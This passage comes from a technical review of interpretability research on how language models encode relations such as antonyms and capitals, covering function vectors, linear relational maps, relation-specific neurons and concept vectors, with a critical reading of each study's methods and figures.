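Each scene contains five objects besides the query object, so a model that named one of them at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL did barely better than that with either four examples or the extracted vector, and the two-point difference between these methods is within sampling error if each scene supplied one question. Training the vector accounted for 48.9 points of the model's 50.9-point improvement.

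OpenFlamingo stayed below 20% in every condition, even though Fu and colleagues had chosen objects that both models could name. Training may have made OpenFlamingo apply the relation more often, or just name a visible object more often, and we can't tell which from a score of 13.6%.

These low scores also raise the possibility that the extraction recovered little about the relation, since the model may still have been guessing after the worked examples. Todd and colleagues left failed prompts out of their averages, but Fu and colleagues' formula averages over all prompts for a relation. If Qwen3-VL did as badly on the extraction scenes as on the new objects, most of the runs in the average were failures.

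The 72.2% is a large improvement, and Qwen3-VL can't have memorised the answers because the objects were new. But the scenes had the same layout as in training. The query object is always near the middle, and the object above it is usually near the top of the picture. A trained vector could do well by making the model name whatever is at the top, ignoring the query word. Asking about an outer object in the same scenes could rule this out. If the query is the bottom object, the right answer for "above" is the middle one, and a vector that makes the model name the top object would fail.

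This shortcut should be less useful for photographs, whose layouts vary more, but photographs allow other shortcuts. People usually wear shirts and ride horses or bicycles, so some agentic questions are easy to guess without looking at the picture. Fu and colleagues also drew the agentic test's 1,000 questions for each of the five relations from only 937 recorded instances. Each instance therefore appears more than five times on average, which makes the results less certain than they would be with 5,000 independent questions.

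Fu and colleagues also injected OpenFlamingo's vectors from the synthetic scenes while the model processed photographs. These vectors did about as well as those extracted from photographs, and better for some relations. They conclude that the vectors capture spatial relations in a form that works across kinds of image. However, OpenFlamingo's vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" are almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96 (1 means the same direction). The part that carries over to photographs could be a component common to all four, such as an instruction to name another object in the picture. Injecting the "below" vector when the right answer is the object above would test this directly, since accuracy should fall if the vectors are specific to their relations.

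### What the scores leave out

Fu et al. and Todd et al. both score only the first token of the answer. This can be too generous. If a model splits the names of capitals into words, "San" counts as correct for El Salvador even if the model would go on to write "San José". It can also be too strict, because the tests accept only one answer per query. "Tiny" is a reasonable opposite of "big", but it counts as an error if the expected word is "small". The scores also don't measure the text the model would write after its answer.

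The choice of baseline also matters. A low score on a bare query such as "big" reflects an ambiguous question, not a lack of knowledge. Fu and colleagues compare their vectors with bare queries and worked examples, but not with a plain question such as "Which object is above the cup?", which would be a more useful comparison for someone who wants to control a model. For the language models, Kang and colleagues find that trained vectors do about as well as ten examples in the prompt. So on these tasks, injection hasn't yet worked much better than a good prompt in language models.

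Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their relations are a narrow selection and suggest adding physical and social ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their analogies all have four terms, whereas people also draw analogies between whole stories. They also say it is unclear whether the models naturally group relations as people do, with "object to component" and "mass to portion" both under "whole to part".

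### Which tests of modularity the results meet

The results on word tasks partly support localisation. If adding the summed output of ten heads raises GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, those heads must carry much of what the model needs to identify the task. The evidence for the visual models is weaker. In a summary for general readers, Fu and colleagues write that "roughly ten components out of thousands" carry most of the information about a relation. To establish this, one would have to silence the ten heads and show that accuracy falls much further than when other heads are silenced. The 72.2% result doesn't support the claim, because it comes from a vector that was altered by training and no longer equals the heads' output.

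Portability has better support, at least when the test is close to the source. Vectors from lists of examples work on queries without examples, on new words and, in Qwen3-VL after training, on new objects. Kang and colleagues also fixed the layer in advance for all relations and didn't adjust the strength for each query, which meets one condition of reliable control. But the best average accuracy on simple relations is 90.0%, so one query in ten is still wrong, and the averages don't show which ones.

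These accuracy scores can't show whether antonyms and capitals use separate parts of the model, or whether an injection leaves other abilities intact. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues measured how their vectors affect unrelated tasks. Their training methods do little to prevent such effects, because the loss doesn't measure performance on other tasks. A vector that ruined the model's arithmetic would have the same loss as one that didn't, provided both had the same length and gave the same probabilities to the right answers.

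## Does each relation have its own parts inside the model?

A vector can make a model give antonyms even if the model uses the same components for antonyms and capitals, so researchers have to compare relations to find out whether they have separate parts. Some describe each relation as a map, a mathematical operation that turns the hidden state of "France" into the one that produces "Paris", and check whether the map for one relation also works for others. Others look for neurons that respond to one relation, switch them off, and see which questions the model gets wrong.

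### Deriving the map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, extracted maps for 47 relations, mainly from GPT-J. Their method starts from a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", which the model completes with "trumpet". Let *s* be the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" at some middle layer. Let *o* be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. All the computation in between is a function *F*:

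*o* = *F*(*s*)

*F* also depends on the words "plays the", but these stay the same for every musician. It contains many non-linear steps. Still, any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so near the hidden state *s*₀ of some other musician we can write

*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀)

Here *W* is the Jacobian, a grid of slopes. Each entry gives how fast one number in the output changes as one number in the input changes. In GPT-J, where a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, *W* has about 16.8 million entries. Multiplying out the brackets gives

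*F*(*s*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Ws*₀

The term *Ws* depends on the musician, while the bias *b* is the same for every musician. Roughly, *b* can favour instruments in general, and *Ws* picks out the trumpet.

The approximation is guaranteed to work only close to *s*₀. Hernandez and colleagues compute *W* and *b* at eight subjects and average the results. The averages will work for new musicians only if *F* has about the same slopes everywhere, which is the hypothesis they want to test.

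In practice the slopes come out too shallow. The model rescales its hidden states before using them, so *W* can give the right direction of change but the wrong size. When Hernandez and colleagues measured the real change between pairs of subjects, it was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for capitals. They therefore multiply *W* by a constant β:

LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

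For example, suppose hidden states were single numbers, and going from France to Italy changed *s* by 2 and *o* by 10. If the slope at each country were 2, *W* alone would predict a change of 4 in *o*, so β would have to be 2.5 to give the actual change of 10. Hernandez and colleagues use β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

They call the result a linear relational embedding (LRE), although it is strictly an affine map because it adds *b*. They measure its faithfulness, which is how often the map's top answer for a new subject matches the model's. They test only subjects for which the model answers correctly, and compare only the first token. At β = 0 the map gives the same answer for every subject, and its average faithfulness over the 47 relations is 17%. This rises to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25.

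Unlike a fixed vector, a matrix can turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", because it can reverse the direction that separates the two words. When Hernandez and colleagues left out the matrix and added only a bias, faithfulness was much lower.

### Capitals and chief executives

Faithfulness exceeds 60% for almost half of the relations, but some maps fail almost completely. The clearest failure is the map from a company to its chief executive. GPT-J names the right person for dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time, at any layer. The model apparently retrieves these names in some more complicated way.

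*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model with seven billion parameters. The table compares a few relations in the two models. Its "causal test" column shows whether the map can also change GPT-J's answer.

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causal test, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
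|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% | not tested |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7.5% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

The figure of 87.5% is less precise than it looks because it represents 21 correct answers for 24 countries. Those 24 include the countries that Rohweder and colleagues used as examples in the prompt or to compute the map. They also chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored. The failure for fathers is much more certain because the data include almost a thousand people.

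Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the maps fail when there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly. The number of answers clearly matters, since picking between two genders is easier than finding a name. But it can't be the whole explanation, because currencies have about as many different answers as capitals and score far lower in both models.

The method could also be at fault, because averaging slopes is a crude way to find a linear map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) instead directly measure how much a linear map's probabilities differ from the model's. They still find that how linear a relation is varies between models and layers, and that rephrasing the relation affects this more in some cases than in others.

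### Running the map backwards

A map might reproduce a model's answers without resembling what the model does. To check, Hernandez and colleagues used the map in reverse. Suppose we want GPT-J to answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Cat Stevens does play the guitar, so let *o*′ be the final hidden state for him. The output has to change by *o*′ − *o*, and the inverse of *W* converts this into a change in the hidden state of "Miles Davis":

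Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

They add Δ*s* to *s* and run the rest of the model as usual. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top answer. Inverting all of *W* works badly because the slope is tiny in some directions, and dividing by a tiny slope produces a huge, mostly random change. They therefore keep only the strongest directions (68 of 4,096 for capitals).

Averaged over the relations, 81% of edits succeeded. For most relations, edits succeed more often than the map correctly predicts the model's answer, and even for chief executives they succeed 31% of the time. So a map that predicts the model's answers poorly can still be used to change them. These are best-case figures, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions separately for each relation to maximise edit success.

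For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues examined in detail, the edits worked about as often as replacing the entire hidden state of "Miles Davis" with that of "Cat Stevens". The researchers take this as causal evidence that the map approximates the model's real computation. It is much weaker evidence that each relation has its own parts, because the test scored only the musician's instrument. An edit that also changed his birthplace and native language, as replacing the entire state does, would have passed too.

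### Is linearity a property of the relation or the subject?

Rohweder and colleagues argue that a linear map works better for "capital of" than for "father of" mostly because of what the subjects' hidden states contain. When a model reads "France", its early layers add many facts about France to the hidden state before it reads a question. If "Paris" is prominent among them, a linear map can read it out. A person's hidden state may contain very little about their father.

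Hernandez and colleagues had already found that a subject's hidden state can contain an answer that the model doesn't output. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then left the same sentence for it to complete. On about 12,000 such prompts, the true answer ranked first in the model's output only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden state of the subject ("England"), the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

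To test their idea, Rohweder and colleagues built what they call an entity lens, which measures what a subject brings to mind when nobody has asked about a relation. It works as follows for France:

1. Take several other countries and put each into the neutral prompt "{} is known for".
2. Compute the Jacobian for each prompt, from the country's hidden state about halfway through the model to the final state. The slopes now describe how a country affects what the model would say about it in general.
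3. Average the Jacobians and multiply the hidden state of "France" by the result.
4. Convert the output into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and find the rank of the model's own answer to the question about the relation (here, "Paris").

In formulas, with *J*ᵢ the Jacobian at reference country *i* and *s*ᵢ its hidden state, the lens for an entity *e* is

mean of *J*ᵢ*s*ₑ

or, in a contrastive version that removes what the countries have in common,

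mean of *J*ᵢ(*s*ₑ − *s*ᵢ)

The ranking is produced without using the word "capital", a list of capitals or a country paired with its capital. A relation's score is the negative logarithm of the answers' median rank across its subjects, so a higher score means the answers rank nearer the top. In OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive lens puts a country's capital at a median rank of about 7, a person's father at about 5,100 and a company's chief executive at about 32,000.

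Over 28 relations, this score correlates with the faithfulness of the LRE at 0.74. Much of the variation in faithfulness must therefore already be present in the subjects' hidden states, because the lens distinguishes capitals from fathers without involving either relation. If the variation came from a separate mechanism for each relation, linear for capitals and non-linear for fathers, the lens should not distinguish them.

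Rohweder and colleagues also ran a check without the lens, letting the model write freely about each subject and recording how often the right answer appeared. The text mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11%. But it mentioned a country's capital only 29% of the time, so this check is a rough guide at best.

The correlation stays between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject is left out, and rises slightly when adjusted for the number of subjects that share an answer. But it is weaker in all six other models tested, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69, and is weakest in GPT-J, the model that produced the original results. It also depends heavily on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B Base, different wordings gave correlations between 0.24 and 0.73.

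Their explanation has a bigger problem within single relations. If prominence makes a fact linear, the map for a relation should work best on the subjects whose answers rank highest in the lens. But within a relation, the median correlation between the two is only 0.24, and for universities and occupations it is clearly negative. Rohweder and colleagues blame the data for much of this. Many people's universities begin with the token "University", so a match on the first token is weak evidence that the model has the right one. Some names also lead the model to the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens showed a word about whistleblowing, probably because of a law firm called Thommessen. These are real flaws, but until someone repeats the test on better data, the lens explains differences between relations much better than differences between facts within a relation.

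### Training frequency

Some facts may be prominent because the model has read them more often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in the training text. They could do this exactly for two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, because the developers had published the training data in the order the models read it. They also had versions of the models saved at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

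How often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, on average, correlated at 0.82 with the success of causal edits. The correlations were lower for subjects alone (0.66) and objects alone (0.59), so it isn't enough for the model to have read about the company and the chief executive separately. Edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. It made little difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps, so frequent joint appearance seems to be nearly sufficient but not necessary.

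Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B. Joint appearances correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone and a much higher correlation for their lens. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Merullo and colleagues measured causal edits and counted joint appearances within shorter stretches of text. Neither study experimented on the training data. One could train two small models on the same text, but add thousands more joint appearances of chosen companies and chief executives to one model's text, and then check whether a linear map appears only in that model.

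If frequency is the main cause, an operator can't assume that a map that works for well-known subjects will also work for obscure ones. Rohweder and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named all 22 capitals correctly. The map gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. It gave "Paris" for both Morocco and Ivory Coast.

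### Does one relation's map work for others?

If each relation had its own map, the map for "city in country" should fail on foods and their countries of origin. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested every map on the subjects of every other relation. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they count an answer as faithful if it is correct, even if the model would not have given it.

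On the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation and poorly on the rest, but several scored above 70% on a relation they weren't made for. The original relations are mostly unrelated in meaning, so Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The maps fell into blocks that worked on each other's subjects. One block had maps whose answers are countries, and another had the maps for the opposites of nouns and adjectives. Maps from blocks with no common property scored zero on each other's subjects. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX.

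Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a property, such as "country", rather than encoding a specific relation. On this view, the model doesn't have separate maps for where a food comes from and where a landmark stands, because both extract the country associated with the subject. This would seriously limit control. If a person was born in one country and works in another, a map for birthplace might return whichever country the model associates more strongly with that person.

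Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears. Three maps for gender scored around 65% on each other's subjects, but with two possible answers, always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. Copying can also raise scores. The map for a word's first letter worked well on superlatives, probably because "hardest" often begins with the same token as "hard". The 93% faithfulness that Hernandez and colleagues report for superlatives may therefore come partly from copying the adjective. The blocks also didn't always match expectations. The gender relations split into one block for roles and another for names, and the relations that Christ and colleagues had grouped under "age" had nothing in common.

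The maps can also be compressed. Stored separately, 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. A shared structure that builds each matrix from a small set of common parts needed fewer than one million and gave more accurate answers than the averaged Jacobians. It also did better than compressing each matrix separately, so the maps share parts even when they can't replace each other. However, the shared structure was trained on correct answers, and it scored only 42% on new subjects from the 79 relations, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

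Except in arithmetic, the shared structure worked for relations left out of training only if training had included a very similar one. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", it produced maps for other additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time. Numbers lie on a regular scale, so it may be possible to work out the map for "plus 7" from its neighbours, but no such scale connects "currency of" to "father of".

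The conclusion that maps capture only properties is slightly too strong. "Capital of" and "largest city of" both return cities, and for many countries they return the same one, so a test on those countries can't distinguish the two relations. Rohweder and colleagues used their 22 countries, for which the answers differ, to find which part of the map distinguishes them. They split each map into a term that depends on the subject and a constant term, which they call the anchor, and then combined the anchor of one relation with the subject term of the other.

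| Anchor | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term of the paired relation | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Each number is a count of right answers for the anchor's relation. With the subject term for largest cities, the anchor for capitals still gave 12 capitals, as many as with its own subject term. So the map distinguishes between the two relations mostly through a constant vector, and the matrix is largely interchangeable. A function vector is supposed to specify the task in a similar way. But the evidence comes from only two pairs of relations, and the maps got only 12 of the 22 countries right even before the terms were swapped. Fathers and mothers would have been a harder test because both answers are people's names, but neither map works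 well enough to try it.

### Neurons for a single relation

LREs summarise what many layers do together, so they can't show which components are involved. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons specific to each relation in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*). They used 12 relations with at least 300 facts each and set aside 50 facts per relation for testing.

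To find the neurons for chief executives, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and kept those it answered correctly. They added four times as many prompts about other relations. They then averaged each feed-forward neuron's output over the tokens in each prompt and measured how well this average separated the prompts about chief executives from the rest. They scored the separation by average precision, which reaches 1 if every prompt about a chief executive produces a higher output than every other prompt. They took the 3,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model, set their outputs to zero and ran the test questions.

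Switching off a relation's neurons clearly lowered accuracy on the facts used to find them, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy also fell for most relations on the test facts, which shared no companies or people with the facts used to find the neurons. These neurons therefore can't just store individual facts about a company such as NVIDIA.

The neurons might still respond to wording, since every prompt about a chief executive contains the word "CEO", including the test prompts. Liu and colleagues translated the questions into five other languages. Switching off the neurons they had found with English prompts usually lowered accuracy in those languages too, which helps to rule out wording as the explanation. In the 13B model, however, the neurons for a landmark's country were essential in English but not in German.

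Liu and colleagues describe three properties of these neurons, the first of which is that their effect is cumulative. Switching off 3,000 neurons makes the model fail on some of a relation's facts but rarely all of them, and switching off more makes it fail on more. The number needed varies widely between relations. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons was enough to reduce accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 switched off.

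They also checked whether each fact depends on a few particular neurons. Across the 12 relations, the model answered 103 test questions correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but incorrectly with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got just 25 of the 103 wrong. It got the other 78 wrong only when both groups were off, so it must have some redundancy. The facts it still got right with neurons off also tended to appear more often in a large public collection of training text, although the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model.

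The second property is that different relations share neurons. In the 7B model, "father" and "mother" have 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, but this could be because the two relations involve mostly the same people. "Occupation" and "position in sport" are a better example. They involve almost none of the same people but still share 297 neurons, while two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11.

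Switching off shared neurons can damage both relations, but not always equally. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport made both models much worse at naming the athlete's position, but removing the neurons for position did little harm to naming the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. Some links are harder to foresee. For example, removing the neurons for constellations made both models worse at naming a landmark's continent.

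The third property is interference, where switching off one relation's neurons can improve the answers for another. For five of the 11 other relations, switching off the neurons raised the 7B model's accuracy on questions about people's mothers. Interference is the least certain of the three properties. With 50 questions per relation, one more right answer raises accuracy by two points, and Liu and colleagues report changes relative to the original accuracy, which makes them look larger when the model starts from a low score. The effect also differed between models. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about continents in the 7B model but worsened them in the 13B model.

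The two models generally differ in which relations affect each other, even though they learned from the same data. Someone who wanted to control a relation through its neurons would therefore have to map the side effects again for every new model.

### How separate are relations?

A model must separate relations to some extent, because it gives different answers when asked for the father and the mother of the same person. There is reasonably good evidence of further separation between relations that have little to do with each other. Maps for countries don't work for antonyms. In Llama 2, switching off up to a few thousand of one relation's neurons often removes much of the model's accuracy on that relation but hardly changes its average accuracy on the other eleven.

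However, the method for selecting neurons favours this result. Liu and colleagues chose the neurons that best distinguish one relation from the others, which excludes any neuron that is equally active for all of them, however much it contributes. Their experiments show that each relation has some distinctive neurons, but not that these do most of the processing. The surviving 20% on occupations suggests that much of it happens elsewhere. The average over eleven relations can also hide a large effect on one of them, as with sport and position.

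The maps also suggest that relations have a large part in common. Before the model reads the question, the hidden state of "France" already contains information for many relations, and nearly the same matrix can extract it for related ones. The part specific to "capital of" may be little more than a vector that determines which kind of city to return. A vector might be enough for control, since injection also supplies a vector. But changing the shared information, or the neurons that process it, would probably change the related relations too.

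So models probably separate families of relations fairly well, but the members of a family much less. Capitals and antonyms are different enough that changing one could leave the other unaffected, while fathers and mothers are not. Nobody has yet shown that the families found with maps are the same as those found with neurons, because Christ et al. and Liu et al. used different models. Running both tests on one model would show whether relations with interchangeable maps also fail together when their neurons are switched off. If they do, an operator could use the blocks to list the relations most at risk from any change.

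## Does the vector carry the relation or the form of the prompt?

An antonym vector comes from prompts with a particular layout, so it can contain information about the layout as well as about antonyms. If the test prompt looks like the source prompts, we can't tell from a high score which of the two the model needed. To find out, researchers keep the relation and change the form of the prompt, for example by asking the question in French or by offering four answers to choose from.

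Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did this with seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple to fruit), cause and effect (rain to wet), translation, past tense and plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple choice), 1,050 in all. The open-ended prompts are the usual lists of questions and answers. The multiple-choice prompts give four options labelled (a) to (d) and end with an opening bracket, so the right answer is a letter. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

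### Finding heads that represent a relation

Opiełka and colleagues ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking uses the average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averages it over all three formats. The second uses representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, to look for heads that represent a relation in the same way whatever the format. For a single head, it works as follows:

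1. Run every prompt and record the head's output at the last token.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every two prompts (0 means a right angle). With 1,050 prompts, this gives 550,725 similarities.
3. Make a second list of the same pairs, with a 1 if the two prompts share a relation and a 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
4. Rank the entries in each list and calculate the correlation between the ranks. This is the head's score.

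For example, take four prompts, one for antonyms and one for plurals in each of two formats, and two heads with invented similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
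| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Head X scores 0.83 because its outputs are most alike for prompts with the same relation. This is the maximum possible here, since the second list contains only zeros and ones. Head Y scores −0.21 because its outputs are most alike for prompts with the same format.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the head's output. The indirect effect measures the output's influence, but not what else the output contains.

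Opiełka and colleagues then summed the outputs of the top few heads from each ranking. The heads with the largest indirect effects give a function vector, and the heads with the highest similarity scores give what they call a concept vector.

The top heads in the two rankings are mostly different, although they lie in similar layers. In all four models, the two top fives have no heads in common. The two top 20s share one head in Llama 8B, none in Llama 70B, four in Qwen 7B and one in Qwen 72B.

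In Llama 8B, the 20 heads that most influence the answer and the 20 that best represent the relation have one head in common. That is about what unrelated rankings would give, since two random sets of 20 from the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. The top 100 heads in each ranking have 28 in common, compared with about ten by chance. Heads that represent the relation well are therefore somewhat more likely than others to influence the answer, but the most influential heads are mostly not the ones that represent it best.

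### What does near-orthogonality mean?

In Llama 70B, function vectors group by prompt format. Vectors from prompts of the same format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they represent seven different relations. Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation give nearly orthogonal vectors. Concept vectors group by relation instead, but they keep some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format.

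Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with a word, as in the other formats, instead of a letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the letter answers alone do not explain the split. Differences in which heads are involved do not fully explain it either. Three heads in Llama 70B rank in the top ten for each of the three formats, and their outputs for the same relation were also nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

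Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that any format-independent part is not linearly accessible. The first claim fits the evidence, but the second goes further than cosine similarity allows. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a format part of length 10 and a relation part of length 3, with all the different parts at right angles. Two relations in the same format then have a similarity of

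10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92

and one relation in two formats has a similarity of

3² / (10² + 3²) = 0.08

These invented lengths roughly reproduce the observed pattern, even though the relation part is exactly the same in both formats and is only small compared with the format part. One could test for such a part by subtracting the average vector for each format and comparing what remains.

Another of their experiments suggests that a shared part exists. They recorded a head's average output on prompts in one format and inserted it into a run on scrambled examples in another format. In Llama 70B, the most effective head's output on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by 0.23 on average. This would be hard to explain if the two formats had nothing in common. In the other direction, the best head's output on open-ended English prompts raised the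 probability of the right multiple-choice letter by only 0.02. The five most effective heads always included at least one of the usual function-vector heads and never one of the top concept-vector heads.

### An antonym for "salty"

To compare how well the vectors control the models, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mix examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation. A prompt might pair "indoor" with "outdoor" and "noise" with "bruit", then end with a new English word. The models tend to translate it, and injecting a vector is meant to make them apply the other relation.

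For the query "salty", Llama 70B gives a 49% probability to the first token of the French translation, "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The table lists the words whose probabilities rise most when antonym vectors from each format are injected, with the increases in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 |
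| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

The French function vector does produce antonyms, since "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. It therefore carries both the relation and the language. The multiple-choice function vector mainly makes the model output an opening bracket, which is how the options begin in the prompts it came from. An operator using it to get antonyms would find none among the words it raises most.

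Some of the French effect might come from the test prompt, which already contains French words. Function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted the French words almost as much as those from French prompts did, so the vectors seem to contain a general "foreign language" signal that the prompt then turns into French. This effect was substantial in the two large models and negligible in the two small ones.

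Opiełka and colleagues also mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. A concept vector from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). So the concept vector seems to strengthen the antonym relation, while the prompt seems to determine the language. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in English.

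The "salty" example is a favourable case for concept vectors, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads and the injection strength using antonym prompts. They multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model. For Llama 8B they used only the best head, so its concept vector is that head's average output.

### What concept vectors can't do

Concept vectors usually have smaller effects than function vectors when the source and test prompts share a format. They also have almost no effect on a bare (zero-shot) query, which is what injection was originally meant for. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that function vectors produced the right answer on about 50% of zero-shot queries in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2%, respectively, for concept vectors.

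A concept vector seems able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one. The ambiguous prompts include several antonym pairs, so the model only has to prefer antonyms to translations. A prompt with only the word "salty" has no antonym task for the vector to strengthen. An operator therefore has to choose between a function vector, which can start the task but may also impose a format, and a concept vector, which carries less of the format but works only if the prompt already shows the relation.

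The evidence about multiple-choice prompts is also less consistent than the "salty" example suggests. In the 2025 study, both kinds of antonym vector taken from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on ambiguous prompts. The concept vectors from English and French had a similarity of 0.8 and steered about equally well, but the similarity fell to 0.7 for multiple choice. In the 2026 study, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts more often kept a positive effect. The studies used different relations, numbers of heads and injection layers, and we can't tell which of these caused the different results.

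It's also unclear what the concept heads do in an ordinary run. Opiełka and colleagues found in 2025 that the concept vector can represent the right relation even when the model answers incorrectly, so later layers evidently don't always use it well. They have since proposed that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or that they may be a backup the model doesn't normally need. Silencing the concept heads and checking whether the function vector loses its relation part would help decide between these explanations.

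### Does rewording the question matter?

Nadaf seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". He extracted a mean-difference vector from each template and injected it into prompts built from each of the other seven. This gave 56 ordered pairs of templates per task, 672 per model and 4,032 across six models with seven to nine billion parameters (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral).

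On tasks where the vectors worked at all, they were only slightly less effective when moved to a different template. The average loss ranged from 1.9 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Gemma to 5.8 in the base version of Mistral. The loss did not differ significantly between pairs of templates in the same style, such as two questions, and pairs in different styles, such as a question and a line of code. Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the prompt's surface form.

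These are some of his results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Relation | No vector or examples | Five worked examples | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capital | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
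| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |

We should read the last column in light of the first, which shows that the model gives 46% of the antonyms without any vector, because the prompt asks for an antonym. Nearly all of Nadaf's templates name the relation in words, so Nadaf's vectors may not have to supply it, whereas the vectors that Todd and colleagues injected into bare queries did.

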